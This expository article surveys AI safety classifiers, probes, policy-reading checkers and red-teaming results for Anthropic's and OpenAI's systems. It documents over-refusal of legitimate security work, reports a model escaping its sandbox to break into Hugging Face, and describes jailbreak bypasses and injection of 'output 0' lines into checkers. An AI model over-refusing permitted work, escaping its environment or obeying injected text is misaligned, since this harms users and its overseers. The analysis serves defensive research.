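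Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, to illustrate how much computation protection requires. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because the governed model has already done the part that takes the most computation, turning the text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

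Such a simple classifier needed two changes to its training to be accurate. Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger the classifier. It also changed how much each position in the text counts. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because half of the examples that begin this way are labelled "harmful". Anthropic instead gave each position t, with averaged score zₜ, a weight proportional to exp(zₜ/τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. The harmless paragraph can then keep a low score with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless answer, which would be enough to stop that answer, gets a heavy penalty.

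The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It did better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as well as the high-compute one. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. This would be a serious fault if the probe alone decided refusals, but in a cascade it mostly causes a few more escalations.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

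With c₁ close to zero and f = 5.5%, the formula gives a cost of about 0.055c₂, roughly one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43c₂.

### Four designs compared

The table shows the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing used by the safeguard | Production queries refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
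|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The computing column shows each design's computing as a percentage of what the older pair of classifiers used, not of what Claude itself uses. If the older pair added 23.7% to the model's computing, as in the 2025 test, then the exchange classifier would add about 36%, the cascade 6.6% and the probe design 0.8%. This conversion is rough, because the designs guarded different models and the same classifier adds a smaller share to a model that needs more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure close to the last of these, an overhead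 of roughly 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0.

The older generation's two refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%, measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in the share of conversations refused, measured on a sample of 5,000, for a 2025 system with a constitution about chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of queries refused in live traffic by a later version of the same design. That version had a constitution covering all CBRN weapons and a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

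Anthropic compares its newest rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% and reports a drop of 87%. The comparison within the table is fairer and shows a drop of about a third. The newest design refuses more queries than the cascade before it, 500 per million against 360. These counts include correct refusals, but because violations are so rare, most flags could well be wrong, for the base-rate reason given earlier. Even so, 500 refusals per million queries is a low rate.

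The evidence on security comes from red teaming, in which people attack a system on the owner's behalf. Participants had access to each guarded model and a set of eight questions. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded the answers against a list of details that an unguarded model had supplied. In the campaign against the newest design, participants spent about 1,736 hours. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak.

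Anthropic presents this as its most robust system, which may be right, but the counts are very small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for checking question and answer together is stronger. The three newer designs had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. But the campaigns also differed in their rewards, in half of the questions and in the models guarded. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks when they attacked the two-classifier cascade with automated tools.

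Some failures came from faults in the surrounding software. In the 2025 bug bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that security requires reliable infrastructure, much as it does for a filter that fails open.

### What an outsider could copy

The last large saving in compute came from reading the governed model's internals, so the newest design is partly a white-box method. Copying it requires access to those internals, which a company has when it runs an open model on its own servers but not when it pays to use Claude.

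The cost fell by a factor of about 43 from the exchange classifier to the newest design. Better classifiers and the cascade, which an outsider could in principle copy, account for a factor of 5.4, and the probe for a further 7.9. The probe matters less than these ratios suggest, because the outside methods had already cut the overhead from about 36% of the cost of running Claude to about 7%, and the probe then cut it to about 1%. Most organisations can afford an overhead of 7%, but for a developer that serves more than a million queries an hour, saving the other six points is worth a great deal of engineering.

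An outsider could also look for a cheaper screen that needs no activations. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a quick topic classifier to select conversations about biology for a more expensive check. If such a screen cost 1% as much as the expensive classifier and escalated 10% of traffic, the formula would give 0.11c₂, about a quarter of the cost of Anthropic's two-classifier cascade. But a weaker screen has to escalate more traffic to catch the same attacks. A topic filter suits a policy about a rare topic, but it would save little for a bank that wants to check whether its assistant recommends shares, because most of the bank's conversations are about money.

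A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so each new model needs a new probe, whereas a company can move an external classifier from one model to another. A business that rents Claude benefits from Anthropic's probe, but the probe enforces Anthropic's list, and the business can't have it trained on a rule of its own.

### Blocked security work

A refusal rate of 0.05% is possible partly because few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. Harmful requests are much harder to separate from legitimate ones in computer security, since defenders study the same flaws that attackers exploit. Anthropic extended its classifiers to this field in June 2026, when it released two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small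 group of vetted organisations. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds to this list a narrow category for work on building frontier language models, and confirms that the two versions have the same weights.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the API don't get this fallback by default. According to SC Media, the cyber safeguards have the same two stages as the newest CBRN system, with a probe that screens the activations and a classifier that makes the final decision.

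At launch, the safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries for the CBRN system. A session can contain many queries, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large and the systems share the same basic design. Most of the gap probably comes from the breadth of the forbidden area and a deliberately cautious threshold.

The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% covers every fallback, including the correct ones, so it is a ceiling on wrongful disruption and not a false-positive rate, as some users thought. It is also an average over all users, and the disruption falls mostly on a few of them. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers flagged all of those and no others, the overall rate would be only 2%, but security teams could not use the model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US reported a fallback rate far above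 5% when testing legitimate security prompts. Routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly listed software flaw, often triggered fallbacks.

Other complaints came within days of the launch. According to the Chinese news report *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (凤凰网, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable would not even read a blog post on the subject. Matt Suiche, a veteran security specialist, said that a request to write secure code counted as cybersecurity work, but he thought it reasonable to block too much at first and loosen the limits later.

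Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company's classifiers block even though Anthropic knows they are probably harmless. The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and it means that a minor jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

The same document reports that on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on both models and Anthropic suspended access. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company's own tests had found that much weaker models could do everything the technique had got Fable to do. Eighteen days is quick for a change to a trained safeguard, but the new classifier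 also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which interrupted ordinary programmers more often.

Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the difference between their scores on a test measures how much useful work the safeguards prevent. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's figures for the September versions, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards, and paddo says the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

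The sharpest criticism is that the safeguards weaken the people they are meant to protect. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's Talos security group, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal delays a defender during an attack, while attackers can choose an open model with fewer restrictions. In Bianco's main example, from July 2026, an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help analyse the break-in, and the company lost time switching to the open model GLM-5.2. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. The advice is sensible, though a single incident can't show how often refusals do serious damage.

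Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) offer broader evidence in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using a US student contest in which teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. They collected 2,390 prompts, all from defenders, and found that three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly vague answers as refusals. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure, but no requests to read logs.

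These refusals came from the models themselves, which developers usually instil through training, and the study did not test separate classifiers like Fable's. Training a model to refuse, a white-box method, can therefore cause the same kind of false refusal as guardrails, and a customer can't correct it by adjusting a threshold.

Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the higher rate was not simply due to people mentioning permission when a task looks risky. Models can also err by believing false claims of authorisation. Anthropic's system card for the September models found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An attacker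 can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can, so neither a model nor a classifier can tell from the text alone whether the work is authorised.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to Fable, which falls back to Opus 5% of the time, was getting Opus all the time, because Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone. This is a good argument for most users, but it is less helpful to a security team when much of its daily work triggers the fallback.

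*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with decreases of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise classifiers and were not needed for safety. Fable still blocks penetration testing (in which a company hires people to attack its own systems) and most biology research.

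For that work, Anthropic checks the customer as well as the text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Verification provides some evidence of who is asking, which a prompt can't. It also brings burdens that computing figures don't include, such as paperwork and, for all users of Mythos-class models, a rule that Anthropic keeps their traffic for 30 days. Customers on Claude's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, without joining a verification programme. A student team like those in the contest may have neither option and would then have to use the fallback model.

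## gpt-oss-safeguard: a checker that reads the policy each time

Most classifiers, including Anthropic's, need retraining when their policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier never receives the policy. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its labels match theirs. The classifier learns an approximation of the policy, and nobody can edit a single rule in it directly.

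In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that receives the policy as text every time it checks something. An operator can rewrite a rule without retraining the model and should get different labels from the next call. This makes it a good test of the claim that black-box enforcement is adaptable, because that claim depends on whether the labels follow the policy text.

### From policy to label

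OpenAI published two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, 20b and 120b, named for their approximate size in billions of weights. Anyone can download, run and modify them. Both are fine-tuned from OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models and follow the approach of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it a policy and some content to label, and rewarding it when its label matched human experts' judgment. The aim was to teach it to apply written policies in general, so that a specific policy could be supplied after training.

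A check has four steps, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes:

1. The operator's software sends the policy as the system message and the content as the user message. The content can be a user's prompt, a governed model's answer or a whole conversation.
2. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, separately from its answer. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.
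3. The model outputs a label in whatever format the policy asks for. This may be a single 0 or 1, or a short record with the number of the violated rule and a reason.
4. The operator's software acts on the label, for example by blocking the answer.

The guide recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, descriptions of violating and permitted content, and four to six borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually". Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000.

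The online shop's rule against legal advice can serve as an example. A very short invented policy might read:

> Return 1 if the reply violates this policy and 0 if it does not.
>
> Violates (1): any statement about the customer's legal rights or options.
>
> Safe (0): an explanation of the shop's own refund procedure.

The shop's assistant drafts this reply: "If the courier won't pay, the small claims court handles disputes like this." The correct label is 1, because going to court is a legal option. The shop's manager then decides that customers should be able to learn that the court exists, and changes one line:

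> Violates (1): a statement about what the customer should do in law, or how likely they are to win.

The same reply should now get a 0, since it neither recommends a claim nor predicts the result. A different reply, "You have a strong case against the courier", should get a 1 under both versions. The manager's edit takes about a minute, whereas Anthropic needed eighteen days to retrain its classifier for Fable 5.

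### How OpenAI tested it

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label each text under all of them. A text counted as correct only if every label matched the reference labels. OpenAI also measured F1 scores on two public datasets. It used its internal policies for a moderation set it had released in 2022, and a short prompt written by hand for ToxicChat, a collection of real users' queries to an open-source chatbot.

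| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score counts a text as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so its accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If each text came with five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get about 46% of texts entirely right. With ten policies, it would need to be right 93% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the score.

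The 120b version of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's much larger general reasoning model, by only 3.1 points, and the 20b version beat it by 0.4, which is close to a tie. OpenAI calls it surprising that such small models came out ahead. Training the original 120b gpt-oss model to apply policies raised its score by about 14 points, far more than the gap of less than 3 points between the 120b and 20b versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. On the two public collections, the 20b version did at least as well as the 120b version, so an organisation that can only afford to run the smaller one probably gives up little.

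These results measure how often the labels are right under a given policy. OpenAI did not edit a policy and check the same text again, so its figures are only indirect evidence of adaptability. The internal test also used OpenAI's own policies, which may resemble those in the training data more than a bank's or a shop's policy would.

An operator can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to find out why it flagged something, which is impossible with a conventional classifier. This helps when a rule turns out to be ambiguous. The reasoning is weaker evidence for an audit, because OpenAI warns that it can contain hallucinated content, including wording that doesn't reflect the operator's policy.

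A checker that takes its rules as text may also follow instructions in the content it checks, such as a line telling it to output 0, a weakness that conventional classifiers mostly avoid. OpenAI tested something similar in chat, using user messages meant to make the model say "access granted" against its system message. The 120b safeguard model passed 73% of these tests and the 20b version 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI doesn't intend the safeguard models for chat, and the result may not carry over to classification, but it is still a concern because their job is to process text from strangers.

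### The price of reasoning

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform.

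*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) timed the 20b version on four A100 graphics processors. The model took 8.1 seconds per input at low reasoning effort, 22.1 at medium and 63.0 at high. On policies written for the study, the extra time did not raise F1, which was 86.7 at low effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high. The policies came in lists of six or seven on average, so a check against a single short policy may well be quicker.

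In the earlier streaming example, 8.1-second checks on input and output would delay the first word to about 17 seconds if every step ran in series, or 9 seconds if the input check ran alongside the governed model. Either delay is too long for live conversation. OpenAI gets around this by using a cascade and, in some cases, running Safety Reasoner asynchronously.

Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. At that level, it adds about 19% to the rest of the compute. This is not far below the 23.7% that Anthropic's first pair of classifiers added to the compute needed to run Claude, though the two companies may not count the same things. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. The 16% is therefore a peak, and some of that compute lets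 OpenAI change the policy after release.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Most of the delay comes from writing out the reasoning. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) removes most of that writing with a system called Latent Policy Guardrail, built on a model with 4 billion weights. For ten steps, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of picking a token. The first four steps are for the user's intent and the other six are for the relevant rules. The model then writes only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

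To train LPG, Li and colleagues had a larger model write out full reasoning for about 40,000 examples. They then adjusted LPG so that its internal state just before the verdict resembled that of a model given the written reasoning. Without this adjustment, accuracy on one test fell by nearly 20 points.

Averaged over two test sets, LPG was right 84.5% of the time and took 0.75 seconds. A model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning but lacked LPG's training scored 71.1% and took 8.4 seconds. DynaGuard-4B, a guardrail that also accepts written policies but gives its verdict directly, scored 70.2% in 0.23 seconds. If LPG checked both input and output in series, the first word in the streaming example would appear after about 2.4 seconds.

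The average combines very different results on the two sets. LPG scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, where each of the 2,000 test examples has one relevant rule, but it had trained on about 7,500 other examples from the same collection. The second set is an altered version of DynaBench. It averages nearly 14 rules per example, and the violated rule is sometimes removed. LPG scored 72.2% there, hardly better than the 71.8% of a larger version of DynaGuard. Both models had trained on DynaBench material. LPG was also tested on a collection it had not trained on, which measures whether web agents break given policies. Its F1 there was 77.9, against 87.8 for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024.

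The internal steps seem to help. A version trained on the same data without them scored 68.1% on the altered DynaBench, about 4 points lower, while written reasoning would have added only another point at nearly five times the delay. Giving up written reasoning is a good trade for most operators, but they lose the explanation, since LPG gives only the number of the violated rule and not why it applies.

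### Reasoning only about hard cases

AdaGuard, a system that Kazemi Rad and colleagues built at the US bank Capital One, writes out its reasoning only for hard cases. For each policy in a list, the model first labels the case as easy or hard, and if it is easy, gives a verdict immediately.

Through reinforcement learning, the model learned when to reason. Whenever it reasoned during training, the software also obtained a verdict on the same case without reasoning and compared the two. The model scored 1.5 if reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict and −1.25 if reasoning had made a correct one wrong. If the case was easy and the verdict was right either way, it scored 0.8, slightly less than for giving the right verdict without reasoning. Without this comparison, the model soon reasoned about every case.

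Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested AdaGuard on about 12,000 inputs from harm categories they had kept out of training. The table gives F1 on these unfamiliar policies and the average delay per input.

| Checker | F1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (4B), never reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard (4B), choosing when to reason | 88.2 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard (4B), always reasoning | 88.2 | 11.6 s |
| Gemma-4-26B | 88.8 | 3.9 s |
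| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 s |

Choosing when to reason cut the delay by about a third without reducing accuracy, as intended. But Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model with more than six times as many weights as AdaGuard, had the best result in the table and was nearly twice as fast as AdaGuard's selective mode. AdaGuard's advantage over Gemma is that it needs less memory, which makes it cheaper to host. For someone who cares mostly about delay, AdaGuard's never-reasoning mode is more attractive than its selective mode, because it saves almost 5 seconds and lowers F1 by 1.6 points.

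Reasoning brought such a small gain partly because it often introduced errors. Near the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, but changed a right verdict to a wrong one in about 17%. Those figures, like the headline scores, come from policies that language models wrote for the study. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say they have not fully tested AdaGuard on badly specified policies, which organisations often write.

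### Retrieving the relevant rules

A company's full rulebook may be far longer than the few hundred tokens that OpenAI recommends, and OpenAI's guide reports small but meaningful losses of accuracy as more policies go into one prompt. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses software to search the policy documents for the passages most similar to the exchange under review, and gives the checker only those passages.

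CourtGuard then runs a debate between copies of a language model. One argues that the answer breaks the retrieved rules and another defends it, over two rounds. A third, the judge, gives the answer two scores from 1 to 3, one for breach of policy and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means the answer is unsafe, 4 means borderline, and 2 or 3 means safe.

Across eight test sets of 50 to 450 items each, the version built on gpt-oss-20b averaged 87% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86, compared with 82% and 0.78 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. WildGuard, a conventional classifier with a fixed policy, reached 86% and 0.84. Debating a written policy therefore brought little benefit on familiar kinds of harm, where a trained classifier already works well.

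The more relevant test replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. CourtGuard had to sort 100 edits, half of them vandalism, and got 90% right. So did gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in a single call, while plain gpt-oss-20b, with the same policy in its prompt, got 86%. With only 100 edits, a gap of four could easily be chance. To adapt CourtGuard, Suleymanov and colleagues left the weights unchanged and swapped the policy, but they also wrote new prompts for the agents, added a step that summarises each edit, retrieved ten passages instead of the standard three, and cut the debate to one round. Their claim that it adapted solely by swapping the policy is therefore overstated, and an organisation that copied the method would need an engineer as well as a new policy.

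CourtGuard is also slow by design, because its standard version makes five model calls one after another. Suleymanov and colleagues list the added delay as a limitation but don't quantify it. The system is better suited to work such as auditing old conversations than to checking live traffic. Retrieval adds another risk, because if the search misses the passage that contains an exception, neither side in the debate can cite that exception.

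### Whether the verdict follows the edit

All these systems accept a new policy without retraining, but they may not apply it. A model has learned from its training what harmful content usually looks like, and it may label content mostly on that basis rather than by the operator's policy.

Li and colleagues tested this directly before they built LPG. They took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list and ran the check again. The correct verdict was now "safe". A general 4B model switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and the version that reasons in writing did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to follow written policies, switched in only 36% and kept flagging the rest after the rule was deleted.

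Shuffling the order of the rules without changing their wording also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. An operator who only tidies up a policy document could therefore change verdicts on content unrelated to the edits.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to what the shop's manager did. The researchers built a small classifier modelled on the decision model Jev. It follows a tree of policies to the relevant rule and judges the content against it, without writing any reasoning. One judgment takes about 58 ms and a complete review about 240 ms, which is fast enough for live use. The researchers edited five kinds of rule, such as how long a company may keep data. For each kind, they prepared six actions whose correct verdict changed with the edit and six whose correct verdict did not.

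The classifier gives two outputs, which failed in different ways. The "compliant" or "violation" output was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 actions whose verdict should have changed, and for all 30 whose verdict should have stayed the same. The "safe" or "unsafe" output got all 30 changes right but wrongly flagged six permitted actions, all of which involved keeping data for 14 days. Sixty actions is a small test, but nine failures in 30 is a lot for edits this simple, and an operator would not have found them by reading the policy.

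Models do even worse with harder policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each and asked models to list the rules a conversation had broken. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent of one another. This fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that could not have appeared in the model's training data. The scoring is strict, as in OpenAI's test. If mistakes were independent, 54.0% would correspond to about 97% accuracy on each rule, and 12.9% to about 90%.

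Few real policies use invented terms, but many give an ordinary phrase a special meaning. The shop's second policy does this, since most people would count "you can go to the small claims court" as at least a mild form of legal advice. An operator should be most wary of untested edits that, like this one, move a rule away from common usage.

### How long a change really takes

OpenAI's guide suggests testing a revised policy on sample content before using it. The shop could take 3,000 past replies, label them under the old and new versions, and have someone read only the replies whose label changed. At 8.1 seconds each, 3,000 checks take just under seven hours one after another, and much less if several run at once. If the edit changed 2% of the labels, the reader would have 60 replies to check, which would take two hours at two minutes each.

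This would catch an edit that changed too much, but it would miss replies whose label should have changed and didn't, which is the fault Li and colleagues found. To catch those, the manager has to write new examples, some that the edit is meant to permit and some that it should still forbid. All this might take a day or two for a modest rule about legal advice, which is much slower than the edit itself but still much faster than retraining.

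A stricter test requires more labels. To be 95% confident that the checker wrongly flags fewer than one permitted reply in a thousand, the operator needs about 3,000 replies that someone has confirmed are permitted, and the checker must flag none of them. At two minutes each, confirming them takes 100 hours. Most of those labels remain valid after the next policy edit, so the first test takes the most work. An organisation that keeps collecting labels may eventually have enough to train a conventional classifier, which would be faster and, by OpenAI's account, possibly more accurate. Supplying the policy as text makes most sense while the rule is new or still changing, or where examples are scarce, and OpenAI recommends it for much the same situations.

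These estimates assume that the manager already knows what the rule should be. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, that developers can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard.

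## From policy documents to checkable rules: where quality is lost

The shop's manager could write a short rule from scratch, but larger organisations usually start from laws, standards and handbooks written for people. Someone has to turn these into separate statements that software can apply. This step is needed even with gpt-oss-safeguard, because it works best with short policies. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for most of this work. Its system, Policy→Tests (P2T), turns a policy document into a list of fixed-format rules that engineers can build into guardrails or tests.

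### How P2T extracts rules

P2T has six stages, some of them optional:

1. Software removes boilerplate and splits the document into paragraphs, each with a label that links later rules to their source. Single sentences worked less well because they often lost a qualifier stated nearby.
2. A filter picks out text that probably contains a duty, a ban or an exception, using cues such as "must" and "except".
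3. A language model writes one or more rules for each passage. Further model calls look for missing or contradictory fields and make small repairs. A logic solver can also search for rules that require and forbid the same thing.
4. Software merges rules that repeat each other.
5. A language model decides whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test, and what evidence the test needs, such as logs, settings, or the AI system's input and output.
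6. If input and output are enough, a language model writes sample prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke a violation.

Each rule records its scope (who must obey it, for which data and in what context), the hazard it addresses, its conditions and exceptions, the requirement itself, the evidence that would show compliance, and the passage it came from.

The whole exercise cost about $20 in model use and took half an hour to three hours per document. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needs five to eight minutes per rule, or roughly four to seven hours for their extract from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The other documents were HIPAA's Privacy Rule for medical data in the US, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI.

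| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Testable from input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 17 | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, in part | 117 | 51 | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 66 | 31 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 105 | 7 |

The paper's own total is 427 rules, because it includes 42 from a source missing from its list.

The last column matters most for black-box enforcement. Only 45 of the 385 rules in the table, about 12%, can be tested from the AI system's inputs and outputs. For example, one rule from the EU AI Act requires a provider to document that other data would not have been enough to detect bias, which no filter on a chatbot's answers can establish. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Articles 9–15, which call for information about datasets,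 logging, human oversight and other matters inside the organisation. A company could therefore have an excellent guardrail and still have done little of what these articles require.

### How good the extracted rules were

To check P2T's output, two people independently marked the passages that contained rules and filled in the same fields, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. P2T produced at least one rule for 71% to 76% of the marked passages in three of the documents, but for only 55% of those in the EU AI Act.

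P2T did much worse at filling in the fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between its fields and the human ones was 0.24 to 0.30, depending on the document. Datla and colleagues write that the rules closely match strong human baselines, which is fair for finding passages but not for stating what those passages require.

Differences in wording could explain some of this. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences about who may read or change which records into rules. The output exactly matched a human annotator's rules for only 44.5% of the sentences, but it was faithful to the original sentence for 95.7%. However, Datla and colleagues mostly used a language model to score similarity of meaning, so different wording should have mattered less. People also found it harder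 to identify a rule's content than to find the rule. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.63 on whom the rule applied to.

Datla and colleagues then built three of the HIPAA rules into NeMo Guardrails as output checks on an assistant, and sent the assistant 60 prompts. The rules limited the use of health data to permitted purposes, kept genetic data out of insurance underwriting, and required that payment for marketing be disclosed.

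| Prompts | Violations without the rules | Violations with them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary | 2% | 0% |
| 20 with a disguised request | 58% | 8% |
| 20 combining several elements | 42% | 6% |
| All 60 | 34% | 5% |

This is a large drop, but the test didn't count wrongly blocked answers, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 0%. The language model that judged the answers also used the extracted rules, not the text of HIPAA. If P2T had mistranslated a rule, the judge would have applied the same mistake and the guardrail would still have scored well.

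### One clause and three ways to lose its meaning

HIPAA's rule on marketing is a good example because it has exceptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), a hospital or insurer must get a person's authorisation before using their health information for marketing. It doesn't need one for a face-to-face communication or a promotional gift of nominal value. P2T's paragraph stage should keep the exceptions with the duty, and the filter should notice "must" and "except". A faithful rule would then look roughly like this:

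- **Who:** a hospital, insurer or other organisation that HIPAA covers
- **Data and context:** protected health information, used for marketing
- **Requirement:** obtain the person's authorisation first
- **Exceptions:** face-to-face communication; promotional gift of nominal value
- **Evidence:** a record of the signed authorisation

If the model leaves a rule's exceptions blank, the rule forbids things that the law allows. One example, from the US health department's guidance page *Marketing*, is a hospital handing new mothers a free package of baby formula as they leave. A guardrail that enforced the rule without its exceptions would stop the hospital's assistant from arranging this. Datla and colleagues list dropped qualifiers and nested exceptions among P2T's recurring failures. Their experiments scored conditions and exceptions, but the format printed in their appendix, which anyone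 copying the system might use, has no field for either and doesn't allow extra fields.

Losing a condition can also make a rule too permissive. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into a NIST program that can't check conditions such as "after registration closes". The program granted more access than the policy allowed for 98 of 715 permissions, or 13.7%. Their safer version denies these permissions until other software has checked the condition.

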